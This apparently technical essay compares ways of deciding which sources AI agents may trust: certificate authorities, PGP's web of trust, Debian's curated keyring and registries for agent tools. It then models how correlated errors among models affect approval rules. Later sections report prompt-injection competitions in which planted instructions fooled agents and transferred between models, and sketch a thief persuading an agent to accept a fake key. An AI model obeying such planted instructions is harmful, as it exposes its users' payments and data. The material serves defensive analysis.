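The company can reduce this risk by limiting what each registry may approve. For example, a registry that specializes in programming tools could be barred from approving anything that handles payments. The company's own software has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a registry could ignore any limit set there. For the few sources that matter most, such as the bank's payment service, the company can also record exactly which key or publisher to expect. Chrome did this for Google's sites in 2011, which led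 to the discovery of the DigiNotar attack.

Delegation can widen a list of trusted sources without its owner noticing. A 2026 incident report on Mozilla's public tracker describes how the certificate authority SECOM signed a certificate for another authority that already had outside organizations operating under it. Chrome then trusted those organizations, although Google had not given its usual approval. A company's list could widen in the same way through an agent tool that calls other tools, or a registry that copies entries from another registry.

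Registries could also adopt public, append-only logs of every approval, new version and withdrawal. An agent's software would refuse any tool that wasn't logged, so an intruder at the registry could no longer secretly approve a malicious tool for one chosen victim. If independent organizations kept the logs, investigators would also have the evidence that DigiNotar's own servers could not provide.

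But Fina's certificates were public for over 18 months, and the package postmark-mcp was public too. A log is useful only if someone has a reason to read it and gets few enough alerts to check each one. Large software companies might watch for impostors using their names, but a developer who maintains an invoice reader in the evenings probably would not.

Symantec's case shows the risk of depending too heavily on one approver or one tool. If every payment at the clerk's company goes through a single invoice reader, her administrators will hesitate to block that reader on the last day of the month, even with good reason. An approved alternative would make it much easier to block. Approvals that expire unless someone renews them, like the roots in Mozilla's store, would also remove entries that nobody has used for years.

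Finally, a block has to reach the software that makes the connection. GitHub's managed settings quickly reach each copy of Copilot, but an agent a programmer set up on a spare server may never receive them. Administrators therefore need a list of their agents as well as a list of the sources those agents may use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A certificate establishes who is at the other end of a connection, not whether they are honest. The thief who sent the false bank account can register a domain that looks like the supplier's and get a valid certificate for it in a few minutes, free of charge. If the clerk's agent visited that site, it would have an encrypted connection to the thief.

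The authorities' task is also much narrower than an administrator's. Software can test in seconds whether an applicant controls a domain, but an administrator who approves an invoice reader has to predict how its developer will behave. Since authorities have failed this often at the simpler task, we should expect more mistakes from reviewers of agent tools. Public logs should work best against impersonation, because a domain's owner knows whether it requested a certificate that appears in the log. Postmark could likewise have recognized postmark-mcp as an impostor, but nobody could have known from an entry for a new tool under its developer's own name that it would start copying invoices six months later.

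There are also fewer main root stores than lists of agent sources. Because only a few companies run these stores, Google could protect Chrome's users around the world from eMudhra's keys in an hour and 40 minutes. Those companies employ specialists, publish incident reports and watch the same authorities, although European lawmakers have disputed how much power they should have. Lists of agent sources mostly belong to individual companies. A mistake on one of these lists exposes a few hundred employees instead of 300,000 people, but far fewer people are looking for it, and other companies may never hear about it.

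That difference may not last. A small firm is likely to copy its list from a large registry or accept whatever its software supplier recommends. If most firms do so, a few registries will hold the position that root stores hold on the web, and an intruder at one of them could reach nearly everyone. The registries could also block a bad tool for nearly everyone, provided that each firm's agents checked for withdrawals instead of relying on a copy of the list saved at installation.

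## What web-of-trust experiments show about decentralized judgment

A company that doesn't want to depend on a few large registries could ask people it already knows which sources are genuine. Users of the encryption program PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, have tried this for more than 30 years. They form a "web of trust", in which they vouch for one another's keys and each user decides whose vouching to trust, instead of accepting a list of certificate authorities.

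### How a key becomes valid

If the supplier signs its invoices, the clerk's software can check the signature with the supplier's public key. But anyone can create a key and put the supplier's name on it, so the clerk needs evidence that the key she uses belongs to the supplier.

The best way for a clerk to check that a key belongs to a supplier is to meet someone who works there and compare the key's fingerprint, a 40-character string computed from it. If the fingerprint matches, she signs the supplier's key with her own to show other people that she has checked it. If she can't arrange a meeting, she can look at who else has signed the key.

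She then has to judge whether each signer's own key is genuine, which PGP users call validity, and whether the signer checks carefully before vouching for anyone, which they call owner trust. She may be certain that a key belongs to her cousin but also know that her cousin signs other people's keys without checking them.

GnuPG is a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, and GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* explains how it combines the two judgments. The clerk gives each signer one of four levels of owner trust (unknown, none, marginal or full), and the program keeps her choices private. By default, a key is valid if it passes two tests:

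1. The clerk has signed it herself, or one fully trusted signer has, or three marginally trusted signers have. The signers' own keys must be valid too.
2. The chain of signatures from her key to this one is no more than five steps long.

Say the clerk has met Ana, Ben and Carla, who keep the accounts at other firms. She has signed their keys and trusts each of them marginally. She has set no trust level for anyone else.

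| Key | Who has signed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's | Ana, Ben and Carla | Valid, with three marginal signers and a chain of two steps |
| A printing firm's | Ana and Ben | Not valid, because it is one signer short |
| The currency service's | The supplier | Not valid, because the clerk hasn't said that she trusts the supplier to vouch for others |
| A thief's, in the supplier's name | 1,000 strangers | Not valid, because none of the signers counts |

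If she decided to trust Ana fully, the printing firm's key would become valid at once. The thief's key would still be invalid, however many identities he invented, so the rule resists Sybil attacks without a central authority.

A chain of signatures is weaker than it looks. In a five-step chain, the clerk checks the first key herself and relies on four other people for the rest. If each of them checks properly 90% of the time, the whole chain is sound only about two-thirds of the time:

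0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Three separate signers whom she knows are much better. If each is wrong 10% of the time and they err independently, all three are wrong only once in 1,000 cases. In *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, Finney warned that many people wrongly thought any path of signatures between two people was enough, when a user can rely on a key only if she knows one of its signers, personally or by reputation.

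### Whether people could use it

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP on 12 people who used email regularly but knew little about cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a signed, encrypted message to five colleagues. Only a third succeeded. Three people accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and seven encrypted it with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it.

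The test provided less evidence about the web of trust, because Whitten and Tygar's minimum standard didn't include signing keys or judging other people's signatures. Still, eight participants downloaded their colleagues' keys, and only three of them wondered whether the keys were genuine. None used PGP's labels for validity and trust. One was reassured because the campaign manager's key had signed all the others. But the manager's key came from the same public server, where an impostor could have posted a full set of false keys that had signed one another.

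Whitten and Tygar suggested hiding the trust labels from beginners, who mostly wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would probably accept any key they found. Most people would then have used encryption without a web of trust.

Later PGP tools were not much easier to use. In a pilot study of PGP 9, Sheng, Broderick and colleagues (2006), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, found that people still had trouble managing keys. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, gave ten pairs of students up to 45 minutes to exchange encrypted messages with Mailvelope, a browser extension. Only one pair finished, the only one with a member who had studied public-key cryptography. In another pair, one student emailed his friend his private key and its password.

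These were small studies of beginners, so they don't show that trained staff would fail. One frustrated student told Ruoti and colleagues, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called," which would be a good decision for the clerk.

### How far the web reached

PGP's users publish their keys on keyservers, public directories that copy one another's records. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, downloaded the whole database as it stood in December 2009 and mapped who had signed whose key:

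| Keys | Number | Share of all keys |
|---|---|---|
| All published keys | 2,725,504 | 100% |
| Working keys that had given or received a signature | 325,410 | 12% |
| Largest group in which a chain led from every key to every other | 44,952 | 1.6% |

The last figure makes the web look worse than it was, because nobody could delete a key from the servers and many of the 2.7 million were probably abandoned. But even among the keys with signatures, only one in seven belonged to the core.

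Inside the core, the web worked fairly well. The best-placed key could reach about 40,100 others within GnuPG's limit of five steps, though three-quarters of keys could reach no more than 30,500. Within three steps, three-quarters could reach no more than 3,300. These figures are upper limits, since a chain helps only someone who trusts the people along it. Most keys in the core also had only one or two signatures from other members, so a user who only marginally trusted those members could not have accepted the key.

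The core was hard to break. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys, about 40,000 of the core's 45,000 keys stayed connected. When they instead removed the keys of three organizations that acted as small certificate authorities within the web, 42,455 stayed connected. No signer was in DigiNotar's position, where one break-in endangered everyone. Still, a few widely accepted signers are convenient even in a web of trust. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from one of the three organizations because it was a quick way to become reachable.

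### Lookalike keys

For years, GnuPG users identified keys by the last eight characters of the fingerprint, because few people want to compare all 40. There are only about 4.3 billion of these short IDs, and in 2014 the programmers Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson showed that this was too few. Evil 32's *Check Your GPG Fingerprints* describes how they used a graphics card to generate a new key with any chosen short ID in about four seconds. They made a lookalike for every key in the "strong set," the web of trust's well-connected core.

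Someone else later uploaded the whole collection to the keyservers. Wolf (2016) reported what seemed to be the first malicious case in *Stop it with those short PGP key IDs!* It was a second key with the same name and short ID as the key of a man called Gustavo. The forger had also copied the short IDs of three keys that had signed the real one. A website that searched for chains between keys compared only short IDs, so it found three false chains to the forged key.

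By August, people had also found lookalikes of keys belonging to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer. *A different sort of "Fake Linus Torvalds"* (Edge, 2016) reports that Kroah-Hartman said the copying covered all 24,000 keys in the strong set and that people knew who had done it. Gustavo's lookalike key was therefore probably part of the same collection, and not an attack on him in particular.

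GnuPG's validity rule would have rejected these keys, because no user had marked the false signers' keys as trusted. Edge argues that the underlying problem was that people did not use the web as its designers intended. They saw the warning about unverified keys so often that they ignored it. A reply in *Collision attack against long Key Ids*, a 2026 discussion on GnuPG's mailing list, similarly points out that the standard's security never relied on shortened IDs. That is true of the mathematics, but the programs displayed short IDs everywhere and accepted them in commands. Developers of agent software repeated the mistake when they matched MCP servers by name.

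### The flooded keyservers

In the early 1990s, PGP's users worried that a government might force a keyserver's operator to replace someone's key, so they designed the servers never to delete anything and to restore missing records from one another. Anyone could also attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the signature would stay there forever.

In June 2019 somebody attached almost 150,000 signatures to the key of Robert J. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's list of frequently asked questions. Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, explains that the keyservers could store that many signatures, but GnuPG became unusable for anyone who downloaded his key. The key of the developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor received about 55,000. Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, found that checking one of his own signatures on a piece of software now took 145 seconds of processor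 time instead of less than one.

The false signatures gave the software too much work but did not make anyone trust a wrong key. People could no longer fetch the affected keys to learn whether their owners had withdrawn them. Hansen also feared that if an attacker flooded the key of a company that distributes Linux, its customers might be unable to install security updates. Ryabitsev (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, a reply from the Linux Foundation, doubted that such an attack would stop work on Linux itself, because he didn't think its developers refreshed their keys from the servers.

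Experts had known about the weakness for more than ten years, and Hansen gives several reasons why nobody had fixed it. The servers' software began as a demonstration for a doctoral thesis, in an unusual programming language, and nobody in the community felt able to rewrite it. Permanence was also part of the whole design, which prevented governments from removing keys but also prevented anyone from removing the spam. Changing that would have meant starting again. And since no central authority ran the network, every operator would have had to agree to install the new version.

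GnuPG's developers could change their own program, and did so within about two weeks. Koch (2019) announced on July 9, in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, that GnuPG would by default ignore the signatures other people had added to keys on the servers. Users could reverse this setting, but those who didn't no longer received these signatures from the keyservers, which had been the main way vouching spread.

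GnuPG 2.2.17 also disrupted a useful application of the web of trust. Arch Linux, a volunteer-run operating system, relied on signatures from a few master keys to recognize new members of its packaging team. Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman* complained the day after the release that the new version stripped those signatures, and Arch's maintainers restored the old behavior a day later.

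Hansen and Gillmor recommended moving to a new keyserver, keys.openpgp.org. It doesn't distribute other people's signatures on a key, and it shows the name on a key only after the owner has confirmed the email address. Its users rely on one operator's email check instead of signatures from people they have chosen to trust.

### Signatures that nobody checked

Until May 2023, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python code, let developers upload a PGP signature with each package. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an audit of the 1,069 keys that had produced about 50,000 signatures over three years. About 30% of the keys were missing from the main keyservers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or lacked a proper link to an identity. That left 36% that anyone could meaningfully verify. Signed files made up at most 0.3% of uploads.

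The audit's standard was also lower than GnuPG's. It checked whether a key was current and had a name properly attached, but not whether a user had any reason to believe the name. Far fewer keys would probably have passed if the audit had required a chain of trusted signers.

Hardly anyone checked the signatures. Warsaw (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, quotes Stufft as knowing of only one tool that verified them, and it belonged to the Debian operating system. When a check failed, Debian's packagers often turned it off or accepted the new key without investigating.

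PyPI's own neglect of GPG signatures may explain some of the decline in their use. In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant replied that PyPI's administrators had talked about removing signature support for years, which discouraged people from adopting it. But use was already low before this neglect. Another participant recalled that 4% of uploads had signatures in 2016.

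PyPI, npm and GitHub have since adopted sigstore, a system that means developers don't have to manage long-lived keys. LWN, a news site for free software, points out that sigstore replaces the web of trust with central authorities that verify who signed a package, and so depends on a few providers.

### Why it worked for Debian

Debian's own developers have had much better results. They are volunteers in many countries, and the project has no employees. In *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, Wolf and González Quiroga (2018) argue that a central key authority would not suit such a flat organization, even though Debian needs very strict identity checks.

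Free software developers sign one another's keys at conferences. Wolf's *Curated Web-of-Trust keyrings for free software projects* describes how people at a small gathering exchange slips of paper with their full fingerprints and check each other's identity, then later sign the keys and mail the results. A conference brings together people who live far apart, so a few days of signing can connect groups that had no link before.

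Debian relies on curators as well as its members' signatures. *Strengthening a curated web of trust in a geographically distributed project* (Wolf and Gallegos-García, 2017) describes how the curators manage the project's keyring, its official collection of keys. Over five years, they also got members to replace nearly all the original keys, because advances in computing had made them too weak. A member with a new key needed new signatures, so the project had to avoid splitting the web during the change. The keyring's survival is reasonable evidence that the method works, though it doesn't show how many impostors the signatures kept out.

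Debian's members have a motive that most PGP users lacked. They need an accepted key to do their work, and an impostor among them could tamper with software they all use. They also have enough technical skill to avoid the mistakes users made in the usability tests, and they can meet in person. When someone leaves or loses a key, the curators can remove it for the entire project.

People who only install Debian don't take part in the web of trust. Their computers come with the project's keys, and Evil 32 quotes a Debian help page explaining that the web of trust doesn't apply to checking packages. So a small web decides who may publish and acts as a central authority for everyone else.

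### Notaries for websites

Two projects tried to give users a similar choice about websites. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented Perspectives in 2008, and the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence in August 2011, a few weeks before the attack on DigiNotar became public.

Perspectives and Convergence both used notaries, which are servers in different parts of the internet. When a user opened her bank's website, her browser compared the key it received with the keys that several notaries had received from the same site. If the keys matched, she was probably connected to the bank. If they differed, someone was probably intercepting her connection. Perspectives' notaries also kept a history, so they could show whether a key had been in use for months or had first appeared that morning. In Convergence, the user chose the notaries and how many had to agree,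 and could drop any she no longer trusted.

Notaries outside Iran would have exposed the false Gmail certificate, because they would have reached the real Gmail. They would not have helped against the hijacking of Ghana's national domain in 2026, when the attackers changed the address records that everyone used. Notaries also gave false alarms about large sites that used several keys at once, and could not reach a company's internal servers.

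Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, explained in September 2011 why Google would not adopt Convergence. He expected almost no users to change the default notaries, so Google would have to choose them. It would probably have to run them too, since Chrome would stop working properly whenever they failed. Google would then learn which sites people visited, and users would depend on one authority instead of many. Convergence hid a user's identity by passing her request through a second notary, but that wouldn't help much if Google ran both.

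The technique is still used, but under central control. Since 2020, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt has checked from several places on the internet that an applicant controls the domain before it issues a certificate, so an attacker who can intercept traffic in only one place will usually fail.

### Tools, incentives and the idea itself

The usability problems and the short IDs were mainly failures of tools. A program could always have compared full fingerprints and refused keys that failed the rule. The flooding was also at least partly a failure of tools. If the servers had published signatures only after the key's owner accepted them, a stranger could not have attached 150,000 to a key.

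People signed few keys because they gained little from it, and better tools would not have changed that. Someone who travels to a meeting and checks a passport does the work, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who use the signature later. Developers on PyPI had little reason to sign packages when nobody checked the signatures, and users had little reason to check when so few packages were signed. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* describes these as social problems, not technical ones. Debian solved them by requiring a signed key to take part.

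The web of trust has two inherent limits. First, a user has to know somebody close to the source. The clerk may know three people who can vouch for a local supplier, but probably nobody who can vouch for a new printing firm abroad. Second, a signature on a key, like a certificate, confirms only who someone is.

### What an agent could take over

An agent would avoid many of the mistakes Whitten and Tygar's participants made. It could compare all 40 characters of a key's fingerprint every time, notice expired keys and follow the validity rule no matter how many warnings it had seen. Ordinary software can do most of that too, but an agent could also find a supplier's key, or help the supplier's staff publish one if they hadn't already.

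However, an agent that tried to check all 150,000 signatures would be easier to disable by flooding than a person who gave up after a minute. The agent should check only signatures from people the clerk has named.

Owner trust, the level of trust a user assigns to each signer, is a harder problem. Ulrich and colleagues thought large-scale forgery was unlikely because users have to set these levels by hand and would rarely do so for a stranger. If the agent sets them, a thief can try to persuade it. He might write that the company's new auditor now vouches for suppliers, and attach a fake key for the auditor. The company should therefore keep trust levels in a file that the agent can read but not change.

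Agents could also make signatures less informative. A person's signature usually means that the signer met the key's owner. An agent could sign thousands of keys an hour, checking each website only briefly, and its signature would then show little more than that the website existed.

Nor would three agents necessarily amount to three opinions. Suppose that each is wrong 10% of the time on its own, but that all three use the same model and a certain kind of forgery fools every copy in 2% of cases. The chance that all three are wrong is then:

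0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021

That is about 20 times the figure for three independent signers. The same problem can affect people, since a good enough fake passport might fool everyone at a key-signing party. But people differ in how closely they check.

The clerk would do best with a small web like Debian's. Suppose ten firms in the same trade buy from the same suppliers, and their accounts staff know one another. Each firm could confirm a supplier's key by phone or in person and sign it. The clerk's agent would accept a change of bank account only if the supplier had signed it with a key that three of the firms had signed. A thief who broke into the supplier's email could send a message but couldn't sign it, unless the supplier kept its private key on the same computer. He could still write that the supplier had lost its old key and enclose a new one. Suppliers do lose keys, so the agent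 should reject the new key until someone at one of the firms has confirmed it with the supplier by phone.

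## How the designs compare when approvals go wrong

If the clerk's agent requires signatures from three firms, one careless firm can't mislead it, but a forgery that fools all three can. The common claim that central control risks one large failure and decentralized control many small ones also depends on whether people make the same mistakes.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 1,000 people use agents, and each decision about a source has a 1% chance per year of letting in a bad one. As with the 200 clerks choosing an invoice reader, the average number of people exposed is the same whether one administrator decides for everyone or they all decide separately:

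1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The spread is very different. For n users and an error rate of p, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a year's total tends to be from the average) is n√(p(1 − p)) with one shared decision and √(np(1 − p)) with independent decisions. Here, the values are 99.5 and 3.1, so the claim is correct if users err independently.

If their errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

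np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 32. The increase is this large because, when one user has approved a bad source, each of the other 999 users has an 11% chance of having done so too, instead of 1%.

The standard deviation alone does not determine the chance of a really bad year. The table uses a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from year to year. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* applies the same kind of model to attacks on computer networks.

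| Users' errors | Standard deviation | Years with no exposures | Years with more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 32 | 65% | 2.6% |
| One shared decision | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

When the correlation is weak, failures that reach more than 100 people are more common than under central control, but they almost never reach all 1,000.

### Better reviewers and bigger prizes

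An administrator whose job is to inspect tools should make fewer mistakes than the users would. If the administrator's error rate is 0.2% and the users' is 1%, central control exposes two people a year on average instead of ten. But the standard deviation under central control is still about 45 people, so a company that one bad year could bankrupt might reasonably prefer decentralized control despite its higher average. If the administrator's error rate is 2%, central control has both the higher average and the larger standard deviation.

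Attackers won't leave these rates alone, because deceiving the administrator brings them 1,000 victims at once. If each serious attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, five attempts a year are enough to cancel the administrator's advantage:

1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.01

Attackers go to great lengths when success would give them access to many systems. In March 2026 they targeted the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests. The maintainer's account, quoted by Solar Designer (2026) on a security mailing list, describes impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the campaign to a North Korean group. According to VentureBeat (2026), axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and the malicious versions were available for about three hours. The security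 firm Huntress confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. The maintainer was not a reviewer, but so many developers relied on him that deceiving him had much the same effect as deceiving one.

Attackers can also gain a lot by targeting many individual users, because sending a false message to 1,000 people takes little more effort than sending it to one, and the same wording may work on every copy of a model.

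### Agents that run on the same model

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. So copies of a model don't behave identically, but they are far from independent. Suppose that an attack that fools one agent has a 50% chance of fooling another copy, and that the overall error rate is 1%. The correlation is then:

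r = (0.5 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.49

With 1,000 users, this gives a standard deviation of about 70, which is closer to what one shared decision would give than to what independent decisions would. The estimate assumes every agent receives the same attack, and it comes from tests of whether agents obeyed planted instructions, not whether they approved bad sources.

Using different models helps, but attacks that beat one model can also work on others. The competition produced 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested, and these worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Entrants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier competition, also found that attacks on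 robust models transferred widely, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Newer models resist these attacks much better, which reduces the error rate, but their remaining errors could still be correlated.

Models also make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

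Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. For k voters, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators did better on the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Even users who decide without AI are therefore probably rarely independent. If the range for people also held for approving sources, the number of wrong approvals among 1,000 such users would have a standard deviation of at least 32.

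### Two arguments about monoculture

Security researchers worried about shared weaknesses long before AI agents. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because one worm could spread through nearly all the world's computers. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against a flaw that the spares have too. They recommended using more than one kind of system. The report's publisher, an industry association that had warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case, had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about spares is sound. It also applies to groups of agents that all run on one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this arrangement the status quo, since making agents different takes extra resources.

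Geer and colleagues also thought that society could protect a few unique, valuable targets by concentrating experts around them, but that ordinary users were much harder to protect. That favors a well-guarded central reviewer over 1,000 clerks with the same software, although DigiNotar was also supposed to be well guarded and was still breached. If the clerks all let one model judge their sources, they share a single weakness, as they would under central control, but have no administrator who can withdraw a bad source for everyone. They would have to wait for the developer to fix the model.

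Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even if nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one that is also available to its rival. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the candidate ranked second. It might have done better with a separate ranking, which could correct an error in the shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the shared ranking even though their hires would be better on average if neither did.

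This result applies less to sources, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Two clerks can use the same good invoice reader without depriving each other of anything. Even in hiring, the effect may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Geer and colleagues' argument is more relevant here, because a flaw in a shared tool can harm everyone who uses it.

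### Approval by one, any or several

A company can also change how many reviewers have to agree. If 100 authorities can each approve a source alone, as in a browser's root store, and each has a 0.1% chance of approving a bad one, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If two of the 100 had to approve it, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the general trade-off for organizations that choose among projects. If each of n reviewers approves a project with probability q, the chance that at least k of them approve it is:

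Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. The table applies the formula to independent reviewers who each approve 5% of bad sources and refuse 10% of good ones:

| Rule | Bad sources approved | Good sources refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 10% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

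Requiring approval from two of three reviewers is better than relying on a single reviewer in both columns, but it takes three times the labor. The number of possible approvers matters as much as the number required. PGP's rule of three marginal signers can be less strict than it looks. If the clerk trusts 20 such signers and each is wrong 5% of the time, a thief who approaches all of them has a 7.5% chance of getting three signatures.

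These figures also assume that the reviewers err independently. If their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found among models, then under the beta-binomial model the two-of-three rule approves 3.9% of bad sources and refuses 8.1% of good ones, which is only slightly better than one reviewer. The real figures could be worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended questions, estimates from pairwise correlations understated the chance of every model failing together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

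Experiments have had mixed results on how much voting helps. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority votes among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Kohli's panel did not beat its best member by a meaningful margin either.

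The results differ mostly because Ron and colleagues compared the vote with an average version, while the other two studies compared it with the best model. A company that knows which reviewer is best should use that one and spend the savings on closer inspection. If it doesn't know, voting protects it from picking a poor one.

### The price in good sources refused

The registries for agent skills give some idea of what strict rules cost. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five automated scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Its counts show how many skills a registry would lose under each rule:

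| Refuse a skill if it is flagged by | Skills refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scanner | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

Most of the refused skills were probably harmless. *Context Matters* also examined 2,887 cases that two of the tools had flagged, looking at each skill along with the project it came from. Only 15 still looked suspicious. A model did most of this work from short extracts, so the exact number is uncertain, but two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and thought all were benign.

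A lenient rule would miss real problems, though. For *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people labeled 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing the scanners' results. Three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the labelers thought needed review. Scanners also tend to flag different problems. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) examined 317 malicious skills and found that 82% of the distinct risks reported were each reported by only one scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly found that 81.9% of flags on ClawHub came from a single scanner. A majority vote would discard most of these warnings, whereas letting any scanner veto a skill would remove almost a third of the marketplace.

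The most sensible response to a single flag is therefore to look more closely at the skill. The check in *Context Matters* cost just under one cent per skill, so repeating it for all 8,402 flagged skills would cost about $82.

If a closer look is impossible, the right rule depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that two reviewers should both have to approve a project if the expected loss from the split decisions is greater than the expected gain:

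a x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂)

Here a is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good one, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer approves a good or a bad one. Suppose one tool in 100 is bad and the reviewers err at the rates in the earlier table. The company should then require both approvals only if the loss from a bad tool is more than about 188 times the gain from a good one. A tool that gives a wrong currency rate would rarely do that much damage, but one that can make payments might. If one tool in 20 were bad, the threshold would drop to 36 times.

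Wrong refusals can be correlated too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Similarly, if one model rejects a small developer's invoice reader because it looks unusual, most agents may refuse it.

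### Time and damage

So far, every exposure has counted the same, but the loss also depends on how long it lasts. If each exposed user loses s at once and d for every day until someone revokes the approval, and that takes t days, the expected yearly loss is:

n × p × (s + d × t)

With the 1,000 users, a 1% error rate, a daily loss of $5,000 per affected user and no immediate loss, the expected loss is $50,000 if an administrator revokes the approval for everyone after one day. It is $1.5 million if users decide separately and take 30 days to find and remove the tool. The administrator could therefore approve bad sources up to 30 times as often as the users do without causing a higher expected loss.

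Large failures may also be noticed sooner than small ones. If each victim has a 1% chance per day of noticing the problem, a single victim takes 100 days on average, but among 1,000 victims somebody almost certainly notices on the first day. Early detection is possible only if victims can see the harm, unlike the secret copying of invoices, and have somewhere to report it. SANS (2026), a security training organization, says the malicious versions of axios were available for two to three hours before they were detected and removed.

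Fast revocation matters less if the damage is immediate. VentureBeat reports that Huntress saw the first axios infection 89 seconds after the release. The malware gave the attackers remote access, and removing the package from the registry didn't remove their access to computers that had already installed it. If each exposure costs $20,000 at once and $5,000 a day afterward, the administrator's advantage in the example shrinks from 30 times to about seven times.

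Capabilities reduce both s and d, whether an administrator, separate users or a committee approves the source. If the payment service limits what an agent can lose to a tenth of the previous amount, the expected loss and its standard deviation also fall to a tenth. With one shared decision and a loss of $5,000 per user, the standard deviation would fall from about $500,000 to $50,000. But a mistake in the limits exposes everyone who shares them.

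### Which numbers rest on evidence

| Quantity | Measured | Assumed here |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong approval | Scanners missed 39–78% of the ClawHub skills that people flagged in one sample | 1% a year for users; 0.1% or 5% for each reviewer |
| Correlation between models | About 0.39 on one language task; 0.74–0.82 in forecasting | That approving sources produces similar correlations |
| Correlation between people | Typically 0.1–0.3 in forecasting | The same |
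| Attackers' extra effort | Individual cases, such as axios | Five attempts a year |
| Good sources refused | 0.1–31% of skills flagged, depending on the rule | 10% for each reviewer |
| Time to revoke | Two to three hours for axios | One day or 30 days |
| Damage per exposure | None of these studies measured it | $5,000 a day |

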